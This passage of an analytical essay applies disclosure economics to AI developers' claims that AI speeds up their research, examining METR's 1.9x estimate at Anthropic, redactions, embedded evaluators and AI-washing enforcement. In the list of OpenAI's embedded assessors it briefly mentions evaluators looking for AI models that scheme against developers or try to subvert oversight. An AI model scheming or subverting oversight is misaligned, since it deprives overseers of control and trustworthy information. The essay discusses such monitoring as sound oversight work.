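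OpenAI has an internal capability index, task success rates and a staff survey, so it could at least make a rough estimate. There is less evidence about Google. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes how Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave METR private information about their internal use of AI, but records of use are not an estimate of speedup. On the assumptions of the worked example, a reader who thinks there is a 75% chance that Google has made an estimate should treat its silence as equally likely to mean that it has no figure or that it is hiding one below 1.67x. For Anthropic the chance is close to 100%, which would put the threshold for hiding an estimate below 1.2x, so ignorance can't explain why it has kept an estimate near 2x out of its public reports.

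## Testing whether the claim can be checked

Unraveling works only if readers can trust what a developer publishes. If a developer at 1.5x could claim 3x without anyone noticing, a developer actually at 3x could not stand out, and readers could no longer treat silence as bad news. Economists call a claim that anyone can make freely and nobody can check cheap talk.

### What readers can learn from cheap talk

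Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a number and a reader who acts on the sender's message. The sender wants the reader to act as if the number were somewhat higher than it is. They showed that the sender can credibly report only which of several ranges the number falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.)

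Suppose again that speedups are spread evenly between 1x and 3x, and that each developer wants readers to overestimate its speedup by 0.2x but no more, because a larger overestimate would later disappoint them. If readers believed exact figures, every developer would add 0.2x to its own. Readers would then subtract 0.2x, developers would add more, and so on.

Developers can still credibly send two vague messages, "low" and "high", but only if the range is split at 1.6x. Readers then take "low" to mean 1.3x and "high" to mean 2.3x. A developer at exactly 1.6x wants an estimate of 1.8x, halfway between the two, so no developer gains by sending the wrong message. A split at 2x would fail because readers would estimate 1.5x or 2.5x, and a developer at 1.9x, which wants an estimate of 2.1x, would say "high".

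| Overestimate the developer wants | Ranges it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 0.05x | 1–1.2x, 1.2–1.6x, 1.6–2.2x, 2.2–3x |
| 0.1x | 1–1.27x, 1.27–1.93x, 1.93–3x |
| 0.2x | 1–1.6x, 1.6–3x |
| 0.5x or more | None, so readers always estimate 2x |

Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the overestimate the developer wants, so the highest claims are the least precise. A developer about to sell shares probably wants an overestimate well above 0.5x. If its claim is cheap talk, investors should ignore it.

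### When lying has a cost

Most lies have drawbacks for the liar. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying records, and people's dislike of lying. In his model these drawbacks grow with the size of the lie, but almost every sender still exaggerates. Readers aren't fooled, because they expect the exaggeration and discount for it. But they would also discount a truthful claim, and so underestimate the sender who made it.

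A simplified version gives a rough sense of the size of the discount. A developer gains one point for each 1x in readers' estimate of its speedup and loses *k* times the square of its exaggeration. With *k* = 1, a developer that overstates its speedup by 0.5x loses 0.25 points. No developer can claim more than 3x, because readers know that no speedup is larger.

| Claim | Readers' estimate, *k* = 1 | Readers' estimate, *k* = 4 |
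|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.18x | 1.38x |
| 2x | 1.57x | 1.88x |
| 2.5x | 2.02x | 2.38x |
| 3x | 2.60x | 2.90x |

(Below the top claim, if *m* is the claim minus 1, readers put the true speedup at 1 + *m* − (1 − e^(−2*km*))/(2*k*).)

With *k* = 1, a developer with a true speedup of 2x claims about 2.47x. Telling the truth would avoid a lying penalty of 0.22 points, but readers would then estimate its speedup at 1.57x instead of 2x, a loss of 0.43 points. Developers above about 2.2x all claim 3x, the highest claim available, so readers can't tell them apart. When the penalty for lying is four times as large, this happens only above 2.8x. Claims in this model are inflated but still informative, whereas cheap talk from a developer that wanted the highest possible estimate would be uninformative.

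Kartik also considers senders who can be vague or silent without penalty. When the sender and reader have sharply opposed interests, raising the cost of lying moves the outcome from no information to complete unraveling. So before interpreting a developer's silence, a reader needs to know how much a false figure would have hurt the developer.

The discount assumes that the developer wants to look fast. Readers of Anthropic's August risk report were worried about AI research going too fast. The report described the company's research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", ETV Bharat reported. A reader who had discounted Anthropic's wording for hype would have adjusted their estimate in the wrong direction.

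### Which speedup claims anyone can check

The cost of a false claim depends largely on who could expose it.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What a reviewer inside the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Research is "significantly faster" | Nothing | Whether the company's own estimates support the phrase |
| Staff say they are 4x or 12x as productive | The questions and sample, if published | The raw answers, but not what staff would have produced without AI |
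| AI writes over 80% of merged code | Almost nothing | The count, from the code repository |
| Agents succeed at 46% of 2–4 hour tasks | Almost nothing | The grading, on a fresh sample of logged tasks |
| Unreleased models are improving faster | Nothing before release | The scores, by rerunning the tests |
| Released models are improving faster | The scores, by rerunning the tests | The scores, and how much computing power went into training |

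Self-rated productivity is hard to verify even with full access. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff had estimated a 6x gain while using Mythos 5, a few months before the 12x estimate. A reviewer could read every response and still not know whether staff output had doubled between the two estimates. To get a reliable comparison with work done without AI, METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants comply.

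A reviewer could confirm Anthropic's 80% code share in an afternoon, but code share measures activity rather than the pace of research. A developer could therefore honestly advertise "independently verified" figures that don't help readers judge how fast its research is moving.

Benchmark trends are a more direct sign of a speedup and easier to check, but the best evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace has otherwise not changed. That is hard to defend given Anthropic's internal models, three of which finished training between July and October. A developer could let outsiders check its internal models' scores later by publishing the scores with dates and then releasing the models, though it may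 never release some of them.

### Puffery

American courts make a related distinction when investors sue over a false statement. They dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning statements too vague or promotional for a reasonable investor to rely on. The federal appeals court that covers California did this in *In re Cutera* (2010), where a company had called its employee relations "good". The court reasoned that investors know how to discount executives' optimism. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the same court repeated its test that a misleading statement must be "capable of objective verification".

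A vague word doesn't always protect the speaker from liability. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), directors told minority shareholders that $42 a share was a "high" value. The Supreme Court held that such a word can be factually false in context, because shareholders expect directors to have a factual basis for it. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), a retailer's managers called its inventory "in good shape" while allegedly knowing otherwise, and the appeals court in New York refused to treat this as puffery.

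"Significantly faster" is therefore probably puffery when it stands alone in a blog post. The phrase would be riskier if the developer's own analysts had found no speedup, and riskier still if it appeared beside a figure that gave it a definite meaning. "Over 80% of merged code" is a factual claim wherever it appears.

Courts can compel a company to produce internal records, so a claim that readers can't check may still be checkable in a lawsuit. This makes it riskier to lie about the share of code written by AI or about task success rates, even though outsiders can't see the data. The added risk is much smaller for exaggerated adjectives. A developer that wants to exaggerate safely should therefore do so in words and keep its numbers accurate, so readers should discount the words more heavily than the numbers.

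### AI-washing cases

Regulators call false claims about a company's use of AI "AI washing". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first such cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Criminal prosecutors began bringing cases the following year, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has pursued similar cases under consumer law.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged |
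|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, March 2024) | Its AI used client data to pick investments | It had no such capability |
| Global Predictions (SEC, March 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false |
| Presto Automation (SEC, January 2025) | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help |
| Nate (SEC and prosecutors, April 2025) | Its AI completed online purchases without people, except in unusual cases | Contract workers did the job, and the automation rate was effectively zero |
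| Workado (FTC, April 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Accuracy on general text was 53% |

Delphia and Global Predictions settled for a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Presto paid no penalty, partly because it had cooperated and was in poor financial condition. Nate's founder, who had raised more than $42 million, faced criminal fraud charges. What Kartik calls the cost of lying can thus range from embarrassment to prison.

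These claims were actionable because each described what a product did at the time, to customers or investors who were paying for it, and because records or tests could settle whether it was true. It was possible to check, for example, whether Presto's orders needed a human. Several of the claims developers make about their research are just as specific. If a developer said that agents completed 46% of a type of task and its logs showed 10%, the case would resemble Presto's.

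A claimed 2x research speedup would be much harder to prove false without an observable baseline. An investigator would need something like an internal estimate of 1.2x that managers had read before claiming 2x. A developer inclined to exaggerate therefore has one more reason not to write such estimates down.

### Why a certifier may reveal little

A developer could instead ask an outsider to vouch for its figure. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier who can verify everything may choose to reveal almost nothing. In the paper's model, a single certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and firms then decide whether to pay.

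Suppose the five developers have speedups of 1.0x, 1.5x, 2.0x, 2.5x and 3.0x, and each 1x in readers' estimate of a developer's speedup is worth $10 million to that developer. The certifier announces that it will certify any developer that pays, whatever its speedup. If readers assume that a developer without a certificate is at 1.0x, all five will pay up to $10 million for one, because it raises readers' estimate to the average of 2.0x. The certifier can earn $50 million, and readers learn nothing. If it published exact speedups instead, the developers at the bottom would not pay, and it could earn at most $22.5 million, by charging the top three $7.5 million each.

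Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure, because a rival that publishes exact figures attracts the best firms. Readers then have reason to suspect a firm that picks the less informative certifier. For this to work with AI developers, readers must know what each evaluator is allowed to publish.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, so it does not fit the model of a certifier that maximises its fees. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it accepts free use of models, and it can't do this work without access, which a developer can refuse next time. A certifier that depends on access could become lenient for much the same reason as one that depends on fees.

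The consultancy Accenture is closer to Lizzeri's certifier. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

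### What came of the September pledges

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit them and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, and his company endorsed "editorial independence".

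Both companies nevertheless sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October and feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, according to the Reuters sources in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's final terms for METR were much better than those early demands. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions.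 METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted text.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, where the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started, need the company's approval to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is dangerous or commercially sensitive, and it wants evaluators to report their evidence and conclusions instead.

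OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to subvert oversight.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.
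- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the arrangement a retreat from the pledge.

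The four assessments may be valuable safety reviews, but none measures how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, so they will give readers no more reason to trust the company's speedup figures. The outside estimate of Anthropic's speedup didn't come from the pledge either, because METR had already begun that work, under terms that let Anthropic redact anything.

### What an evaluator must be free to see and say

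*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo, 2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The same approach would suit claims about research speedups. To check the claim "AI has doubled our pace of research", an evaluator would need the scores of unreleased models, a history of the company's computing power and staff numbers, and the company's own estimates with the calculations behind them. Anthropic gave METR most of this, along with about 15 staff interviews, so developers can provide it when they want to.

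The evaluator also has to choose its own samples. If the developer picks the tasks or the staff to interview, even an honest evaluator will report an unrepresentative result. Apollo's limited choice of interviewees would matter even more in a speedup review, because enthusiastic users of AI may give very different answers from colleagues who spend much of their time correcting its output.

An evaluator's report that the developer can block but not edit is still verifiable information, meaning information that a firm can withhold but not falsify. The power to block the report therefore does not in itself make it cheap talk. But as with a developer's pledge to track an indicator, readers have to know what to expect and when, so the evaluator must be free to announce the review, its scope and its due date before anyone knows the result.

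Redactions are harder to interpret because the developer can remove the awkward parts and publish the rest. The developer should therefore not be able to redact the evaluator's estimate, its margin of error or its view of the developer's public claim. The supporting evidence can stay private if the evaluator can describe what is missing and how much its conclusion depends on it. METR had a version of this role in October 2025, when it saw Anthropic's risk report with and without redactions and commented on what the company had redacted. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that right as essential to the pilot.

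Even if the evaluator has these freedoms, readers who can't see the evidence have to trust its competence and honesty. A second evaluator with the same access would reduce the need for that trust, particularly if each published its estimate before seeing the other's.

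## Estimating what disclosure would give rivals

A developer that knows its research speedup and can prove it may still withhold the figure because rivals would see it too. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, called information proprietary if disclosing it lowers the present value of the firm's future cash flows. Economists call this loss a proprietary cost. Verrecchia (1983) showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* that a cost of disclosure stops the unraveling partway, even when everyone knows the firm has the information and believes what it publishes.

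### The threshold

In Verrecchia's model, publishing costs the firm the same amount whatever its figure is. The firm publishes only if its figure minus that cost is higher than the figure readers would estimate if it stayed silent.

Suppose again that speedups are spread evenly between 1x and 3x, and that publishing hurts a developer as much as a drop of *c* in readers' estimate of its speedup. Developers below the threshold *t* stay silent, so readers put a silent developer at the average of that group, (1 + *t*)/2. A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent:

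*t* − *c* = (1 + *t*)/2, so *t* = 1 + 2*c*

If the cost of disclosure is 0.4x, the threshold is 1.8x. The 40% of developers below it stay silent, and readers estimate their speedup at 1.4x. A developer at 1.7x could prove its figure, but it stays silent because disclosure would leave it with 1.3x after the cost, which is less than readers' estimate of 1.4x.

| Cost of publishing | Disclosure threshold | Developers that stay silent | Readers' estimate of a silent developer |
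|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 1.2x | 10% | 1.1x |
| 0.4x | 1.8x | 40% | 1.4x |
| 0.7x | 2.4x | 70% | 1.7x |
| 1x or more | None | All | 2x |

Once the disclosure cost exceeds 0.5x, even developers with above-average speedups stay silent. Readers' doubt about whether a developer has measured its speedup could not explain that silence. At a cost of 0.7x, a developer with a 2.3x speedup discloses nothing, and a reader who took this to mean 1x would greatly underestimate the speedup.

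The relevant cost of disclosure is the money a developer would lose to rivals divided by the money it would gain from each 1x increase in readers' estimate of the speedup. If rivals' use of the figure would cost the developer $4 billion and each 1x adds $10 billion to its value, the cost is 0.4x. If the developer is about to sell shares and each 1x is worth $40 billion, the cost falls to 0.1x and the disclosure threshold falls from 1.8x to 1.2x, even though rivals would gain just as much.

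Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains Verrecchia's later result that the more precise a firm's information is, the more the firm suffers by withholding it, and the lower its threshold for disclosing. Suppose a speedup estimate is so rough that readers move only halfway from 2x towards whatever the developer publishes. Publishing 2.4x then raises their estimate to only 2.2x. With a cost of 0.4x, the threshold rises from 1.8x to 2.6x, and 80% of developers stay silent. Readers put a silent developer at 1.9x, so they learn almost nothing from silence. Speedup estimates are rough enough to make this a serious possibility.

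A very secretive industry is not necessarily one where the pressure to disclose is strongest. When outsiders know less, a good developer has more to gain by standing out, but disclosure may also cost more, because rivals often don't know what investors don't know. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) models firms for which a larger information gap also means a higher cost of disclosure. In the example, if speedups ranged from 1x to 5x and the cost stayed at 0.4x, only 20% of developers would be silent instead of 40%. If the cost doubled along with the range, 40% would again be silent.

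### When the best figures cost the most

A fixed cost is a simplification, since a rival that learns of a 1.1x speedup has little reason to change its plans, while one that learns of a 3x speedup may change them completely. *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) models a firm that wants a high share price but does not want to provoke a competitor. Full disclosure is always one possible outcome, and sometimes there is another in which the firm withholds two separate ranges of figures.

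For example, suppose that publishing a speedup of up to 2.75x does a developer no harm, but that rivals who believe its speedup is higher spend heavily to catch up. This hurts the developer as much as a drop of 1.5x in readers' estimate of its speedup. Readers put a silent developer at 1.75x, the average over all silent developers. Developers between 1.75x and 2.75x publish. Those below 1.75x stay silent because publishing would lower readers' estimate, and those above 2.75x stay silent to avoid provoking rivals. A developer at 3x would be left with the equivalent of 1.5x if it published, which is worse than the 1.75x it gets by staying silent.

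Half of all developers are silent in this example, and a quarter of those have speedups above 2.75x. Their presence makes silence look better than it otherwise would, which helps the developers with poor figures. (If readers took any silence to mean 1x, even the developer at 3x would publish, so full disclosure is possible here too.)

A reader can sometimes tell which of the two silent groups a developer belongs to from its earlier disclosures. If it published a speedup of 1.5x, then 1.7x, and then stopped, its speedup is more likely to have grown too large for it to want to disclose than to have fallen. A developer that has never published a figure could belong to either group.

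### What a rival could do with each item

A speedup report contains much more than one number, and some of its contents would help rivals far more than others.

Rivals can learn from the headline number that spending heavily on AI agents can pay off, but not how to make it pay off. OpenAI and Google can learn much of this from their own research, so the number would be most useful to a developer that had not yet committed the money. Keeping the number secret may not protect much, since outsiders can make a rough estimate from published activity measures, as Kwa did from Anthropic's code figure. If the number covers unreleased models, rivals can also see how strong the next product may be and bring forward their own launches.

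The split between computing power, data and algorithms is more valuable because a rival can use it to decide where to spend. A rival might have four promising research programmes, each costing $500 million, of which only one will work. If it tried them in random order, it would pay for 2.5 programmes on average, or $1.25 billion. If it learned which one would work from a competitor's report, it would save $750 million and the time it would have spent on the failures.

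A rival that learns the details of a developer's bottlenecks can avoid dead ends the developer has already explored, or it can exploit the weakness. For example, if a developer is waiting for chips to run its experiments, a rival may outbid it for the next batch. Forecasts of a future model's performance would give rivals a target to beat.

Disclosures about tools and workflows vary the most in how much they would help rivals. A rival can adopt a good working habit within days, but it can't copy a workflow that depends on a model it doesn't have. Employees who change jobs also take their habits with them, so secrecy protects this kind of knowledge only for a while.

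OpenAI's November report gives some idea of what a developer considers safe to publish. It included the success rates of OpenAI's agents on different tasks and the spending of their heaviest users. In October, agent use by researchers at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000 a day at list prices, up 105% from September. These figures show rivals where OpenAI's agents are weak and how much its researchers use them, but not how to build better agents.

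### What METR found at Anthropic

The best test of these ideas is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, in which the company disclosed a speedup figure but withheld most of the explanation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and that their effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people.

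METR saw much of what a rival would want. thezvi quotes METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic and data efficiency, computing power used for training, and records attributing progress to particular staff members. Anthropic also supplied internal analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model. It refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

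One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

#### The 1.9x estimate

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That means Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

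The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

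METR therefore also gave an overall judgement based on everything it had seen: Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR. The team was not unanimous. According to thezvi, it had not expected a substantial acceleration, so confirmation bias is unlikely to explain the result.

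#### How much of it came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, while other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Converting the 1.9x into a research speedup requires this share, because the 1.9x compares Anthropic's progress with its own past rate, not with what its progress would be without AI. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it added 0.72, and progress without that contribution would have run at 1.18 times the old rate. AI's recent contribution therefore made research about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). The same calculation gives 1.4x and 2.1x at the two ends of the confidence interval. The full research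 speedup should be somewhat higher, because Anthropic already had some help from AI before October 2025.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on the redacted material. The Indian Express notes that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

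| Subject | What METR could publish | What it could not describe publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | 1.9x on the index, about 2x overall | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes | AI probably the main cause, faster growth in training compute ruled out | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Future progress | No significant bottlenecks seen for the next 12 months, with low confidence | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

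Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how detailed METR's estimates of the acceleration could be. METR concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

Separately from the redactions, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion about this.

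Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In a public reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that exactly what was driving the speedup was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He called this a trade-off, and thought that Anthropic had made the right call but was still assessing the pros and cons.

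### How well the theory fits

In Verrecchia's original model, a firm either publishes or withholds a single figure. Applying the model to METR's assessment means treating each item separately and comparing what Anthropic gains by publishing it with what rivals would gain. The headline impresses investors, but rivals learn little from it. The estimates of algorithmic progress would make the headline more convincing, but they could also help a rival decide what to work on. On this reading, the theory predicts roughly the pattern of disclosure Anthropic chose.

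However, this prediction is easy to fit to any pattern of redactions after the fact. Nobody outside Anthropic can observe how much disclosing each item would hurt the company, so a reader could simply assume that whatever is missing was harmful to disclose. A fairer test is to rank the items by their usefulness to rivals before looking at what was removed. Anthropic's redactions fit the prediction reasonably well on this test, with some exceptions. For example, the public version still says that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration and that METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. Both statements could encourage a rival to invest in automating its own research.

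The headline figure of 1.9x in METR's report gave rivals little new information. The Haiku 5.5 system card had already reported an acceleration of 1.7x, and thezvi notes that the Opus 5.5 system card had reported at least 1.5x about six weeks before that report. The rise to 1.9x came from adding newer unreleased models. Anthropic also could not have withheld the figure quietly, because METR had the right to tell readers that an important finding was missing.

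The earlier figures also limit how large the proprietary cost can be. In the worked example, a developer that publishes 1.5x must have a threshold of 1.5x or lower, so its cost is at most 0.25x. Yet Anthropic left a central estimate just below 2x out of the public version of its August risk report, which METR reviewed separately. For proprietary cost alone to explain that omission, it would have to be about 0.5x, and the headline figure's value to rivals is unlikely to have halved within weeks. The figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the example's even spread of speedups is only an assumption, but fear of rivals looks like an incomplete explanation for the omission.

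There is good reason not to raise or lower the estimate because of Anthropic's redactions, since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In Verrecchia's model, withheld figures are worse on average than published ones, but that inference is weaker here because METR saw the evidence and still reached its conclusions. thezvi even takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. AI's 80% share deserves more caution than the 1.9x, because Anthropic removed the kind of evidence that would separate AI's effect from that of hiring or better algorithms.

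### Protecting profits or slowing others down

McCandlish's two reasons are hard to separate because both concern what other developers would do with the information. A method that helps a rival catch up hurts Anthropic's business, and it also makes the world less safe if faster AI progress is dangerous. Anthropic told METR that the material could speed up other developers, which is consistent with either reason.

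In the model, the two costs add up. A developer with a commercial cost of 0.4x and no concern for safety has a threshold of 1.8x. If it also gives the danger of speeding up others a weight of 0.3x, its total cost is 0.7x and its threshold is 2.4x. A developer with a commercial cost of 0.7x and no concern for safety has the same threshold, so the two would withhold the same figures.

Outsiders can better tell why a developer is withholding information when that information matters to only one of the two motives. An old training method that every leading developer already uses has little commercial value, but it could still help a less advanced developer catch up. A developer that withholds it is probably worried about safety. By contrast, the overall split of computing power between safety and capabilities would reveal something about a company's strategy, but would hardly help anyone build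 models faster. Safety is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop that check, although there may have been a practical obstacle.

Time could also help separate commercial from safety reasons for redaction. A secret loses its commercial value once the main rivals have discovered it. If Anthropic then released the redacted material, that would suggest it had mainly been protecting its lead. If it continued to withhold methods that would still help weaker developers, the safety reason would look more credible. Outsiders could run this test only if METR had permission to say later which redactions had become obsolete.

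A proposal for mutual exchange would reveal more about a developer's motives. Suppose the leading developers could agree to disclose simultaneously what was driving their speedups. A developer that cared only about its competitive position might accept, because it would learn as much as it gave away. One that feared faster progress everywhere should refuse, since all of them would speed up, but it should be more willing to share the same information confidentially with officials who could act on the risk. thezvi endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not depend on the company's willingness to share.

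A developer's other business decisions are also evidence of why it withholds information. If it withholds its methods to avoid speeding up others but sells its best coding agents to any AI company that can pay, its decisions protect its profits more consistently than they slow others down. After METR's report, critics made the broader argument that Anthropic contradicts itself by warning about the pace of AI while adding to it.

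For now, the commercial motive is enough to explain nearly all of the redactions, and any company in Anthropic's position would have it. The safety motive may well be sincere. Anthropic gave METR access that a company interested only in secrecy could have refused, which is some evidence of sincerity, but a favourable outside review also helps a company preparing to sell shares. METR reported Anthropic's general explanation for the redactions without endorsing it. An evaluator could do more to settle the question of motive by recording the reason for each redaction and saying whether it agreed.

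## Predicting disclosure of intermediate results in a research race

Rivals that learn a developer's research speedup may copy its methods or launch sooner, but they may also reconsider whether they can catch up. Suppose two developers have equally good models today, and AI speeds up research 2x at one and 1.2x at the other. A year from now, the faster developer will be ahead by the amount of progress that would take 0.8 years without AI. Its speedup is an intermediate result because it shows who is likely to lead before anyone has won. Proprietary-cost models treat rivals' reactions as a loss to the firm that discloses, but in a race the firm can also gain, because a discouraged rival may quit.

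### Making a rival give up

Suppose the winner of a race earns $10 billion, and a rival has to spend another $3 billion to finish. The rival thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, so it expects to earn $4 billion and stays in the race. If it learns of the leader's speedup and lowers its estimate to 20%, it expects only $2 billion and quits. But if it also learns a method from the disclosure that raises its chance from 20% to 35%, it expects $3.5 billion and stays.

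To see what the leader gains, suppose it also has $3 billion left to spend and its true chance of winning is 80% if it says nothing.

| What the leader publishes | Rival's estimate of its chance | Rival's expected profit from continuing | Rival's decision | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | $1 billion | Continues | $5 billion |
| The speedup | 20% | −$1 billion | Quits | $7 billion |
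| The speedup and the method | 35% | $0.5 billion | Continues | $3.5 billion |

The leader gains $2 billion by publishing only the figure and loses $1.5 billion by adding the method. The rival breaks even at a 30% chance of winning, so the leader can share some know-how as long as it raises the rival's chance by less than 10 percentage points.

*Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) gives a similar example, in which a firm that is behind puts its chance of winning at 60% when it is really 20%. Disclosure deters the firm only because of that mistake. If the firm had already known its true chance, it would have quit without being told.

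In Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2004), disclosure works by convincing the rival that the leader is committed to finishing. Each firm's intermediate result is a number between 0 and 1, and a better result leads on average to a more valuable product. The leader, which gets its result first, publishes either its exact result or nothing. A rival with a worse result can use what the leader publishes to close part of the gap.

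For example, suppose that finishing costs 0.5, that a product's value falls anywhere between the firm's intermediate result and 1, and that each firm earns 20% less from its product if both finish. Solving Gill's model for these numbers gives:

| Share of the gap that the rival can close | Results the leader abandons | Results it publishes | Results it pursues in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.18 | Above 0.18 | None |
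| 50% | Below 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.31 | Above 0.31 |
| 90% | Below 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.26 | Above 0.26 |

A leader with a middling result publishes it because the rival might otherwise think the leader had given up. A leader with an excellent result keeps quiet, because if publishing let the rival close half the gap, the rival would be strong enough to continue. As in Wagenhofer's model, both the best and the worst firms may stay silent.

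Gill also found that a leader in a fiercely competitive market may never publish its intermediate results. The rival already assumes that the leader will continue, so publishing could only help the rival. This case seems closer to frontier AI, since people already expect Anthropic and OpenAI to train another model, even without a speedup figure.

Some announcements look like signals of commitment. Gill's example is a 2003 press release in which Boeing said that giving its planned 7E7 airliner a development name "signals the company's commitment" to building it. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028, towards which it says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express. But in its November report, OpenAI warns readers not to take its speedup data as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops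 its own successors. A company trying to scare rivals out of the race would be unlikely to add that disclaimer.

### Publishing to block a patent

Firms sometimes publish research to stop a competitor from patenting it, a practice known as defensive publication. Patent examiners compare each application with the prior art, roughly everything already public. Parchomovsky's *Publish or Perish* (2000) argued that a firm losing a patent race could therefore publish its results to narrow or block the leader's patent, and so remain free to use its own work.

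Lichtman and colleagues doubted that this would happen often. American law at the time favoured the first inventor, and a firm with a real chance of overtaking the leader might spoil its own patent by publishing. The United States switched to a first-to-file system in 2013, so an inventor that delays its application is now at greater risk from a rival's publication.

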